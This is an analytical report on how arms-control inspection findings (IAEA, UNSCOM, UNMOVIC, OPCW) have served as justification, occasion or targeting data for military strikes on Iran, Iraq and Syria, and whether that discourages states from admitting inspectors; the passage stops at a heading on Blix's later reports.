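# Inspection Findings as Grounds for Military Attack, and Whether They Deter States from Accepting Inspectors

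## How inspectors reach a finding and how it can be used for an attack

Under many arms-control treaties, inspectors check whether a state is keeping its promises and report what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material. UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy* reports that about 182 countries had agreements with the IAEA in 2024. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations also set up two special bodies to inspect Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. UNSCOM carried out inspections until 1998, and UNMOVIC did so in 2002 and 2003. All these inspections lead to verification findings, which are formal conclusions by the inspectors, or the body they report to, about whether a state is meeting its obligations.

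Governments have pointed to inspectors' findings when they bombed or invaded the inspected state. The United States and Britain did so in Iraq in 1998 and again in 2003. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, one day after the IAEA's governing board voted that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, and the United States soon joined in. Inspectors mostly work by consent, so a government that expects their reports to help an enemy has a reason to keep them out even if it has nothing to hide. How often governments act on that reason is hard to establish. The question also matters for advanced AI, because anyone who wants to verify limits on it will have to persuade governments to admit inspectors.

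### From declaration to referral

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids nuclear weapons to all its members except five recognised nuclear powers, and requires the rest to sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Each agreement sets out what the state must declare and what IAEA inspectors may check. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the template for these agreements.

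Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, the state reports all the nuclear material it must place under safeguards. It then reports changes in the stock monthly. It also supplies design information for each facility: its purpose, capacity, location, and the layout of the equipment that handles nuclear material.

Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find on site. On routine visits they check the reports against the plant's records, measure and sample the material, and use seals and surveillance equipment to monitor it between visits. If the Agency thinks the state's information is inadequate, it may make a special inspection, which can include places that routine inspections don't cover. The Agency needs the state's consent to each inspector, and the state can object to one at any time. The matter goes to the Agency's governing board only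 if repeated refusals impede inspections. States may also choose to accept an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the Agency more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activities.

Most of this work produces accounting figures. Under the model agreement, the technical conclusion is the amount of material that inspectors cannot account for in each accounting area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy.

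The Secretariat, the IAEA's professional staff under its Director General, does this work. The Agency's Statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), forbids the staff to take instructions from anyone outside the Agency. It requires inspectors to report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. In practice, the Secretariat is selective about what it reports to the Board. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, explains in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* that most violations appear only in an annual report, if at all. The staff single out a case when the violation makes the agreement unworkable, when it suggests that material has gone or may have gone to weapons or an unknown purpose, or when there is any sign of interest in weapons.

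The Board can also order a report. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Director General's report of 31 May, gave the "comprehensive and updated assessment" that the Board had asked to receive by that spring. IAEA staff supplied the content, but the governments on the Board had chosen the subject and the deadline.

The process becomes political when it reaches the Board, where 35 member governments decide by a simple majority of those voting. Their delegates vote on instructions from their capitals. The Secretariat usually leaves the term "non-compliance" to the Board. Jenkins recalls a period when the Director General insisted that staff use synonyms such as "breach of the obligation to comply". In *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, written for the London defence think tank RUSI, Darya Dolzikova notes that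 the May 2025 report on Iran described some conduct as "contrary to its obligations" but did not use the term "non-compliance". She concedes that Iran's complaint about politics may have some substance when applied to the Board's vote, but finds it unconvincing when applied to the Secretariat, whose concerns about Iran appear in reports by several Directors General.

The Board's political judgment can also spare a state from a formal finding of non-compliance. In 2004 inspectors reported that South Koreans had produced small quantities of fissile material, the kind that can fuel a bomb, in experiments the country had never declared. The Board noted this with concern, accepted the South Korean government's assurance that it had not known, and made no formal finding. It also made none over Egypt's failures to declare, which came before it from 2005. In *IAEA safeguards*, the safeguards specialist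 John Carlson (2022) lists six states that the Board had found non-compliant by the time he wrote: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). The date for Iran is when the Board reported it to the UN Security Council; the Board had made the finding in September 2005.

As the last step, the Board reports non-compliance to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Statute requires this ("shall report") but sets no deadline. When Jenkins wrote, the Board had reported within days of the finding in every case except Iran's. After June 2025 it again put off reporting Iran, at one meeting after another, for more than a year, according to Britain, France, Germany and the United States in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with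 eight abstentions. According to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China hold vetoes.

The IAEA's own penalties are mild and do not involve force. The Board can cut off nuclear assistance and call for the return of materials, and the General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator's privileges. A state cannot appeal to an outside tribunal if the Board finds that the Agency cannot rule out diversion to weapons, although the model agreement sends other unsettled disputes to arbitration.

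### What a finding of non-compliance establishes

For a word with such consequences, "non-compliance" is remarkably loose. It does not appear in the NPT or in the model agreement, and the Statute uses it without defining it. Carlson reads it as the violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose, which treaty lawyers call a material breach. (The phrase had a career of its own over Iraq, where the agreement in question was the 1991 ceasefire and governments argued that breaching it revived an old authorisation to use force.)

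Carlson thinks the vagueness could damage the system's credibility, and he wants the IAEA and its members to reach a common understanding. Jenkins thinks a precise definition would be risky because a majority could use it to excuse a dangerous case that fell outside the wording, and because governments could no longer hold back a finding while diplomacy continues. That is a fair argument for a Board that wants to avoid escalation, but a government considering an attack may also sit on the Board and sponsor the resolution, as the United States did in June 2025.

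The most serious basis for a finding is diversion, which Carlson defines as the use of nuclear material for a forbidden purpose, in practice for weapons. It covers material the state never declared as well as material missing from a declared plant. The negotiators of the model agreement knew that inspectors would rarely catch a state diverting material, so they let the Board act when the Agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion took place. They also wrote "purposes unknown" into the aim of safeguards so that the Agency would not have to prove what missing material was for.

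A headline can easily turn "unable to verify that no material was diverted" into "diversion found". The original wording means only that inspectors don't know whether material was diverted, which may be because the state denied them access. A year after the bombing of Iran, the IAEA Board resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) recorded that the Agency was "unable to draw a conclusion" about uranium that Iran had declared earlier, which inspectors had since been unable to check but which might not have moved.

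There is also no agreement on how much evidence the Board needs. Carlson would require the Board to apply the balance of probabilities before concluding that a state diverted material for an unknown purpose. He holds that not knowing the purpose is not enough to support that conclusion, and that the state must have a chance to explain. Jenkins, describing the Board's practice, found that its members were satisfied with evidence or even just grounds for suspicion.

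Saying that inspectors have found a weapons programme is a still stronger claim, because it means that a state is doing organised work towards a bomb and intends to build one. The Board has never required evidence of such a programme to find non-compliance. In the five cases that Jenkins reviewed, members looked for grounds to suspect that a state intended to gain the *capacity* to produce nuclear weapons, a much lower bar than evidence that it intended to make them. Alvira, a former fellow in the Agency's safeguards department, concludes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026) that a finding of non-compliance does not confirm a secret weapons programme, though people may take it for proof of one. The IAEA's resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), found non-compliance and inability to verify in separate paragraphs.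 It did not find that Iran had diverted nuclear material or had a weapons programme.

Inspection findings can also be misread as clearing a state. Inspectors who cannot see enough to establish a violation cannot rule one out either, yet the Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* says that the absence of any evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of the country's programme.

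### What the law says about force

None of these conclusions gives any government a right to attack. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, and the Charter allows two exceptions. Article 42 lets the Security Council take action by air, sea or land forces once it considers milder measures inadequate. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that uses this right must immediately report its actions to the Council. These reports are valuable evidence because each is a dated, official record of the state's stated reasons for using force.

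The IAEA has no part in either exception. A Board finding can bring a matter before the Security Council, which then decides for itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities after the 2006 referral. When Iran refused, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions but never authorised force.

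Lawyers disagree about whether a state may attack to prevent a danger that has not yet arrived. Opinio Juris' *The Erosion of Authority* (2025) contrasts Marko Milanovic, who judged the June 2025 strikes illegal, with Michael Schmitt, who argued that they could be lawful. The International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* describes other defenders of the strikes, who held that Israel and Iran were already in conflict and that waiting could be catastrophic. The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell replied that there was no organised fighting between the two countries when Israel attacked. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted the Board's resolution but saw no legal basis for the attacks.

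A government that justifies an attack as part of an existing conflict does not need the Board's vote for authority. It can still cite the vote as evidence to support a claim that it faces a nuclear threat, because the vote records an independent body's judgment that something is wrong.

### Justification, occasion and targeting

Inspection can give an attacker a justification, an occasion or information about targets. One attack may involve all three, and each requires a different kind of evidence to prove.

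A finding serves as *justification* when the attacker cites it to explain why the attack was right or lawful. This is the easiest use to document. Researchers can compare the wording of Article 51 letters, speeches to parliaments and statements in the Security Council with what the inspectors wrote. If the inspectors reported that they could not verify something and a minister announced that the state was building a bomb, the minister used the inspectors' authority to support a claim they had not made.

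An attacker can easily cite a finding, but that does not show that the finding caused the attack. There must also be some reason to think the attack would not have happened without it. For example, the report may have swung a divided cabinet, or an ally's support may have depended on it. Plans and orders that predate the report are evidence against a causal role, as is an attacker's own statement that other information drove the decision. Dolzikova of RUSI observes that Israel cited its own intelligence as the basis for its decision in 2025. She also points to Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq's nuclear facilities were under IAEA safeguards. A government that is set on attacking may use a finding as an excuse, but it may also attack without one.

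A finding is the *occasion* for an attack when it determines the date. The attacker has already decided, or nearly so, and waits for the report because the days after it are diplomatically convenient. Good evidence would be an order that was conditional on the report, or an attack that was postponed when the report was delayed. Closeness in time is much weaker evidence. The Board meets about five times a year, so governments can anticipate its sessions, and the same crisis can lead to both a harsh resolution and an air raid. Alvira mentions reports that Israel timed its strikes to the resolution and used it as a *casus belli*, a ground for war. The one-day gap is consistent with that account, but also with the air force having chosen the date for its own reasons.

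Inspection data serves as *targeting information* when it helps an attacker choose a site or hit it. States' declarations include locations and layouts, which an attack planner would want. The 1972 model agreement bars the Agency from passing such information to any state, organisation or person, but lets it give the Board, which is made up of governments, specific information that the Board needs. A state may ask to keep its most sensitive design papers on its own premises and have inspectors read them there. The agreement mentions only commercial and industrial secrets by name.

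Proof that inspection data was used for an attack would be testimony from inspectors or intelligence officers, documents showing that the data was passed on, or a strike on a room that outsiders could have known about only through inspection. A strike on a large declared plant proves very little, since satellites and spies can also find one. Governments may fear a leak even without proof. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran wrote to the IAEA in November 2026 about the need to ensure that information on its nuclear programme is not "disclosed, misused or exploited".

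### The chill and its forms

Fear of any of these uses may produce a chill, meaning that a state becomes less willing to admit inspectors or give them information. In an early warning of this, Dolzikova wrote for RUSI in July 2025 that the strikes on Iran risked convincing other states that openness helps adversaries "identify potential targets or justify attacks".

The bluntest way to restrict inspections is to refuse inspectors entry. A state can also limit access by opening a power reactor but closing its uranium plants, by objecting to particular inspectors, or by turning down an Additional Protocol. If it withholds declarations, inspectors may still visit the sites they know about, but they lose track of what else exists and how much material there is. In September 2025, an EU (2025) statement said that the Agency had had no access since 13 June to any safeguarded facility in Iran except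 the Bushehr power plant, and that it had received none of the reports Iran legally owed it.

The most drastic step is to leave the NPT. This also ends the state's safeguards agreement, because the model agreement stays in force only while the state belongs to the treaty. Quitting only the IAEA would not end the safeguards agreement, because the model agreement provides for states that are not IAEA members.

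The word "because" makes the definition hard to apply, since a state may also shut inspectors out to hide something, to trade access for concessions, or because the site has been destroyed. The Arms Control Association reports that in September 2026 Iran's ambassador called safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible", while Iran's president said that verification would have to be part of a diplomatic agreement. By November, the Associated Press reported, Iran was telling the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack. Only the November reason is a chill as defined here, and a government has a strong incentive to give that reason whatever its real motive.

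Some of the conduct also began before the bombing. In its resolution of June 2025, the IAEA had already complained that Iran was refusing to supply design information on new and planned facilities. A persuasive case for a chilling effect therefore needs a state that became less open after an attack or a threat, and preferably one with little to hide. Even that test will miss a government that was considering an Additional Protocol and quietly dropped the idea after seeing another country's plants attacked, because its behaviour would not visibly change.

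## Iraq in 1998 and Syria in 2018: one bombing after a finding, one before

On 16 December 1998 the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq, a day after the chairman of UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully with his inspectors. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed a Syrian research centre where inspectors had recently found no sign of a violation. They were retaliating for a suspected gas attack elsewhere that inspectors had not yet been able to investigate. Syria let inspectors back into the centre before the end of 2018.

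### Butler's letter

The terms that ended the Gulf War required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq stopped weapons inspections in August 1998 and blocked routine monitoring on 31 October. The United States and Britain prepared to attack. On 14 November, with American aircraft already in the air, Iraq promised full cooperation and President Clinton called off the raid.

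The Security Council left it to UNSCOM and the IAEA to judge whether Iraq was keeping its promise, according to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*. If they reported full cooperation, the Council would begin a "comprehensive review" of Iraq's compliance, which Iraq hoped would lead to the end of sanctions. Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had warned that they would strike without further notice if Iraq broke its promise. When the inspectors returned on 17 November, UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, must have known that a bad report could bring an attack.

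In a letter to Secretary-General Kofi Annan on 15 December, reprinted as *The Iraq Crisis*, Butler (1998) described the month. His most serious complaints were about documents. UNSCOM had asked for 12 sets of papers on chemical weapons and missiles. Iraq answered one request, with 64 pages that did not seem to contain what the inspectors wanted. It also refused to return a paper that inspectors had found at air force headquarters in July. The paper recorded Iraq's use of "special munitions" in the 1980s and would have helped the inspectors estimate how many chemical weapons might be left.

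Routine monitoring went better. Butler wrote that Iraq cooperated with most of these inspections, though officials had restricted the photographing of bombs, kept a team out of a site because it was a Friday, and withheld missile test data that they used to supply. Inspectors also made surprise visits to sites that Iraq had never declared and got into all but one, which belonged to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group. Iraq said it had no authority there.

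The main confrontation came during a search of six sites for hidden weapons material. UNSCOM had chosen one site, a headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath Party, because of what Butler called "solid evidence" that it held banned items. The Iraqis demanded a formal letter stating what the team was looking for, and the team never got satisfactory access. At two other sites, the Iraqis had removed anything relevant before the inspectors arrived, and Butler then ended the search early.

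He concluded that Iraq "did not provide the full cooperation it promised" and that UNSCOM could not do its substantive disarmament work. He did not report that the inspectors had found any banned weapons that month.

The IAEA gave a much more favourable account of its own work. Annan (1998) sent the Security Council both reports in *Lettre datée du 15 décembre 1998*. The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, counted 28 inspections of known nuclear sites, 11 of new ones and 113 visits to collect environmental samples, and was satisfied with Iraq's cooperation in all of them. Annan described UNSCOM's report as a "mixed picture". He suggested that the Council could put off its review, give Iraq more time, or go ahead with the review anyway, but he did not suggest force.

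Iraq's ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, protested that Butler had condemned his country over five incidents out of 300 inspection operations (UN Security Council, *3955th Meeting*, 1998). That ratio is weak evidence of cooperation, because a government with something to hide could open hundreds of harmless sites and close only the few that mattered. Hamdoon also left out other problems Butler had described, including the missile data and the bomb photographs. But his complaint has some force against the American account, which left out nearly everything that Butler's letter said had gone well.

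### How Clinton used it

Clinton (1998), in *Address to the Nation Announcing Military Strikes on Iraq*, told Americans that Iraq had failed to cooperate in "four out of the five categories" inspectors had tested. He said that Iraq had "repeatedly blocked" them from suspect sites. Butler's letter supports this only loosely. In the four weeks it covered, he described one outright failure to enter a suspect site under Iraqi control, plus the Friday visit and the dispute over the Mojahedin. Clinton did not mention that most monitoring had gone smoothly. He also left out the IAEA's report, although he named Iraq's nuclear programme as a target.

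Clinton also misquoted Butler's conclusion. Butler had written that UNSCOM was unable to conduct "the substantive disarmament work mandated to it", but Clinton, who said he was quoting, read out "the work mandated to it". The omission makes it appear that the monitoring had failed as well. Clinton then added that the inspectors were in effect calling their own work "a sham", which Butler had not written.

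The report was only part of Clinton's case. He argued that Iraq could rebuild its weapons programmes within months if inspections were weak, and that nobody would believe American threats if he let Iraq break the promise it had made in November. At the Security Council, American and British diplomats based their legal argument on the Council's resolutions. The American representative Peter Burleigh accused Iraq of "flagrant material breach" of the 1991 ceasefire resolution, an argument both governments used again in 2003. The Chinese ambassador replied that the two governments had made UNSCOM's reports their main argument for force, and that "perhaps that was precisely the purpose of those reports".

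### Whether the report was written to fit the attack

Planning for the attack, which the Pentagon named Operation Desert Fox, began well before Butler wrote his letter. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Desert Fox* dates the planning to the autumn of 1998. *With Advance Word on U.N. Report, Clinton Set Strikes in Motion* (Broder and Crossette, 1998), published in the *New York Times* on 18 December, cites participants who said Butler had briefed American officials on his conclusions as early as Friday 11 December. On Sunday, Clinton secretly ordered the Pentagon to begin a 72-hour countdown. Butler delivered his report on Tuesday, and Clinton made his final decision hours later.

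Some critics accused American officials of helping to write the report. Dixon, in the Australian paper *Green Left Weekly*, quoted a *Washington Post* story in which unnamed sources said officials had "played a direct role in shaping Butler's text". Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, called the report distorted and complained that Butler had then withdrawn all his staff from Iraq without consulting the Council. Butler answered that he had always planned to report on that Monday or Tuesday, that his experts had supplied the facts, and that the report "danced to no one's tune".

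It is well established that Washington knew the conclusions early, but the evidence that it changed them is much weaker. The letter's content is a reason to doubt that it did, since someone drafting a pretext for war would have had little reason to record that most monitoring inspections went well. Broder and Crossette also found that the conclusions matched the weekly reports Butler had been sending to the UN for a month.

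The best evidence of the report's role comes from the defence secretary, William Cohen, who said that the United States had been ready to strike at any time in December but would not act until Butler had filed his report and officials knew what it contained. The report was therefore the occasion for the attack, and may have been necessary for it. Clinton had called off one raid when Iraq promised to cooperate, and a report that it was cooperating would have left him with little public case for another. He also had few dates to choose from, because he was in Israel until Tuesday and did not want to begin bombing during Ramadan, which started that weekend. The House of Representatives was about to vote on impeaching him, and Republicans accused him of using the strikes to delay the vote.

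The bombing lasted 70 hours. Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNSCOM Era Apparently Ended by American and British Bombardment* (1998) reported at least 42 civilian deaths. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, estimated that 600 to 2,000 members of Iraq's Republican Guard had died.

### Spying through UNSCOM

Three weeks after the bombing began, Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* article *UNSCOM colluded with US* that, according to people close to Annan, Annan had evidence he found convincing that inspectors had helped American eavesdropping. Annan's spokesman denied the same day that Annan had such evidence, saying "We have only rumours" and that Butler had "categorically denied" the allegations (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999).

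American officials then confirmed much of the story. They said the United States had monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's security forces on and off for nearly three years (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). UNSCOM had its own reason to listen, because the forces that guarded Saddam also hid Iraq's weapons and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs.

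In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial scanners and recorders into Iraq, with the approval of Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus. UNSCOM sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that relayed the signals to its National Security Agency. Washington passed on what it considered relevant to disarmament, but only to Butler and his American deputy. It kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Saddam's government. American officials called this a bonus that fell within UNSCOM's mandate, and said the material they kept had been of little use against Saddam. UNSCOM could not check what they withheld.

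In March 1999 the *Post*, relying on unnamed officials, reported a second operation, which is harder to defend. American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation had nothing to do with disarmament and that UNSCOM did not know about it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, White House spokesman David Leavy acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether it had kept this from UNSCOM. He denied that the United States had used any intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow the Iraqi government.

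The claim that UNSCOM's work helped to choose the targets comes mainly from the defence analyst William Arkin. In his *Washington Post* article *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, Arkin (1999) wrote that UNSCOM's folders for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used in December. He had the target list and had spoken or written to almost a dozen unnamed officers and analysts who knew about the planning.

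The target list fits his account. Of 100 targets, 49 belonged to the Iraqi leadership and the organisations that protected it, and only 13 were connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The planners had picked out the security service's computer centre and the barracks of individual battalions inside a single complex. UNSCOM had spent years studying these organisations, and American planners had not known about many of the sites in 1991, though American satellites or Iraqi defectors might have supplied some of this detail.

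Arkin also described how inspection could leave the sites that inspectors knew best most exposed to bombing, even when Iraq had let cameras in. Zinni had insisted on hitting only sites that planners could identify with a high degree of certainty. The suspected missile plants on the list were all under UNSCOM's cameras, and UNSCOM had catalogued the machines there that Iraq could not replace. Arkin wrote that planners left out suspected chemical and biological production sites because they could not locate actual weapons work precisely enough. Cohen gave a different reason, saying that some of these buildings also had civilian uses and he wanted to avoid casualties.

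### Iraq without inspectors

On 21 December, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said, "The moment America and Britain launched missiles against Iraq they killed UNSCOM." Iraq announced that the inspectors would never return and that it would discuss monitoring only after the UN lifted sanctions. In February, Butler announced that he would not seek another term. A UN panel reported in March that inspectors had dealt with most of Iraq's banned programmes but that important gaps remained, especially over biological weapons. It recommended that UNSCOM employ its own inspectors wherever possible, rather than experts lent by governments. Springer links this advice to the reports of spying.

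Inspectors did not return until November 2002, under UNMOVIC. Their long absence is weak evidence that the bombing deterred Iraq from accepting them, because Iraq had stopped inspections twice in 1998 before the bombing and had wanted the sanctions lifted all along. The attack and the spying reports gave Iraq a much better public argument for refusing inspectors. They may also have hardened the refusal, because Iraq now had evidence that letting inspectors in could help its enemies. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all worried that the spying charges would make future arms-control agreements harder to verify.

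### Barzah and Douma

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the treaty banning chemical weapons. In November 2016 its Executive Council, made up of member governments, ordered inspections of two branches of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre, at Barzah and Jamrayah. Inspectors finished their second round on 22 November 2017 and sent samples for analysis. In March 2018 the OPCW reported that the samples "did not indicate the presence of scheduled chemicals", meaning those on the treaty's control lists. The team had also seen no activities inconsistent with Syria's obligations.

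The inspectors had reported only on what they saw and sampled during visits that ended almost five months before the strike, so the Libertarian Institute's *Chemical Facility Hit in Syria Strike Cleared Twice by Inspectors in 2017* (2018) goes too far in treating their findings as proof that the site was clean. The OPCW's Director-General (2018) noted the good result at Barzah, but in the same statement he reported that his staff still could not confirm that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was "accurate and complete". The staff had also asked Syria further questions about the research centre and were still reviewing the answers in late February.

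On 7 April 2018, rescuers and medics reported that a chemical attack had killed dozens of people in Douma, a town near Damascus. Syria and Russia said the attack was staged. The OPCW sent an advance team on 12 April and more staff the next day. The United States, Britain and France attacked Syria on 14 April. According to the OPCW (2018), its full team was in Damascus on 15 April. The inspectors first reached Douma on 21 April.

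The United States and France accused Russia of causing that last delay by blocking the team, according to IDSA's *CBW News* (2018), while the OPCW cited security after a UN party scouting the route met a large crowd at one site and gunfire at the other. Neither explanation helps account for the strikes, because the three governments had acted before the full team was in the country.

The United States, Britain and France had no inspectors' finding on Douma to cite, so they relied on their own assessments that Syria was responsible. President Trump said the aim was to deter the production, spread and use of chemical weapons. President Macron said Syria had crossed a red line that France had set the year before. Britain published a legal case based on humanitarian intervention, arguing that force was lawful as a last resort to prevent further suffering from chemical attacks. The UN Charter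 does not mention this exception to its ban on force, and many states reject it.

The OPCW later found reasonable grounds to believe that chlorine was used as a weapon in Douma, and in 2023 that the Syrian air force was responsible. These findings support what the three governments claimed about Douma, but they don't show what was happening at Barzah. American officials had called Barzah the "heart" of Syria's chemical weapons programme, according to the Libertarian Institute, and they may have had intelligence that the inspectors lacked. But the inspectors' report had gone to the Security Council (2018) in late March, so all three governments had access to it when they chose to bomb the site.

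Syria responded differently from Iraq. In June 2018 it destroyed its last two declared chemical weapons production facilities, and the OPCW verified the work in July, according to SIPRI. Late that year inspectors returned to Barzah and Jamrayah and found construction under way, according to Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020). The OPCW told Syria to give notice of such work in future. Syria was still withholding information, as it had before the strikes. The doubts about its declaration proved well founded. Inspectors visited more sites in 2025, after the Assad government fell, and a UN official told the Security Council in March 2026 that at least two of them might be sites Syria should have declared, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

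The two bombings could discourage a government from admitting inspectors. An adverse report determined when the 1998 attack began, and a favourable report did not protect the site bombed in 2018, just as safeguards had not protected the Osirak reactor in 1981. But on 14 November 1998, aircraft already on their way to attack Iraq turned back because it had promised to readmit inspectors.

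## Iraq, 2002–2003: inspectors' reports in the case for invasion

Iraq readmitted inspectors on 27 November 2002, while the United States and Britain were again threatening force. This time the Security Council had made inspection part of the legal terms of the dispute. In three and a half months the inspectors got into every site they asked to see. They found no hidden weapons beyond a few empty chemical warheads, but Iraq could not account for large amounts of chemical and biological agent from its old programmes. The UN flew the inspectors out on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began within two days.

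### A final opportunity

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441* on 8 November 2002. In paragraph 1, the Council found Iraq already in "material breach" of the 1991 ceasefire terms, in particular because it had failed to cooperate with inspectors. In paragraph 2, it gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" and set up a tougher inspection regime. The inspectors therefore could not clear Iraq of the earlier breach and could only report on whether it was now complying.

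Iraq had 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. UNMOVIC and the IAEA gained the right to enter any building, including the presidential sites for which Iraq had won special conditions in 1998, and to interview people without Iraqi officials present, abroad if necessary. The inspectors had to start work within 45 days and update the Council 60 days later.

The paragraphs that followed made the link to force. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declarations "and" failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach, to be "reported to the Council for assessment". Paragraph 11 ordered the heads of UNMOVIC and the IAEA to report immediately if Iraq interfered with inspections or failed to disarm. Under paragraph 12, the Council would meet at once after any such report "to consider the situation". In paragraph 13, the Council recalled its warnings of "serious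 consequences".

In *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, the Arms Control Association explains that France and Russia thought the original American and British wording set too low a threshold for war and gave the Council too small a role. The Council compromised on a text that did not say who would decide that Iraq had missed its chance, or whether anyone could use force if the Council's meeting ended without a decision.

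### What the inspectors reported

Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA briefed the Council on 27 January, 14 February and 7 March 2003. Neither man presented these briefings as the report of interference that paragraph 11 called for. The January one was the update that the resolution required, and in March Blix said that he would report it if Iraq persisted in attaching conditions to inspections. The two men gave these running totals:

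| Briefing | UNMOVIC (chemical, biological, missiles) | IAEA (nuclear) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites | 139 inspections at 106 sites |
| 14 February | more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites | 177 inspections at 125 sites |
| 7 March | no total given | 218 inspections at 141 sites |

In the January briefing, *An Update on Inspection*, which was the harshest, Blix (2003) divided cooperation into "process" and "substance". He said that Iraq had cooperated "rather well" on process, because inspectors had entered every site they wanted, promptly with one exception. But he complained that Iraq would not guarantee the safety of surveillance flights without extra conditions, and that none of the 11 people his staff had asked to interview privately had agreed.

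On substance he was much more critical. Iraq's declaration ran to 12,000 pages, most of them reprints, and did not seem to contain evidence that would settle any of the old questions. He cited the air force paper that Iraq had refused to return in 1998 and had now handed over. It recorded that Iraq dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but Iraq had declared 19,500. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

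Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but it had no convincing evidence of this. Blix saw "strong indications" that Iraq had made more and kept some. Iraq had also resubmitted an old document without the table that showed a large import of bacterial growth media, enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Someone had renumbered the pages, which made the omission look deliberate.

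These gaps in Iraq's accounts can mean hidden weapons or bad records. Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq possessed banned weapons nor that it had none. But he had also said, near the start, that Iraq did not seem to have reached "a genuine acceptance" of disarmament, "not even today". His own judgment of Iraq's attitude was far easier to quote than the figures on bombs.

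ElBaradei's report that day, the first of three the IAEA published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, was much more favourable to Iraq. He had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. If Iraq actively helped, he expected to give credible assurance within a few months that it had no such programme, which he said "could help us avoid a war".

His conclusion contradicted American intelligence. In October 2002 the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* had reported that most analysts believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA's *Key Judgments* from the same month expressed "significant concern" over Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which could be used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for conventional rockets.

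The IAEA checked this by collecting design papers, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. Its experts asked why Iraq had specified such precise dimensions, and learned that Iraqi engineers had first set them before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that successive committees had altered them as the project struggled. On 7 March ElBaradei reported that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in one. His staff had also compared documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger with letters from Niger's government, and found the documents were not authentic. After three months, he said, the IAEA had "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

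The nuclear inspectors could say more than UNMOVIC partly because they had less to resolve. By 1998 the IAEA had destroyed or removed what it knew of Iraq's nuclear programme, and nuclear work leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can look for in air and water samples. UNMOVIC had to assess Iraq's claim that it had destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present, and Iraq said that most of the records were gone. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could still measure what Iraq had poured into the ground twelve years earlier.

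### Blix's later reports

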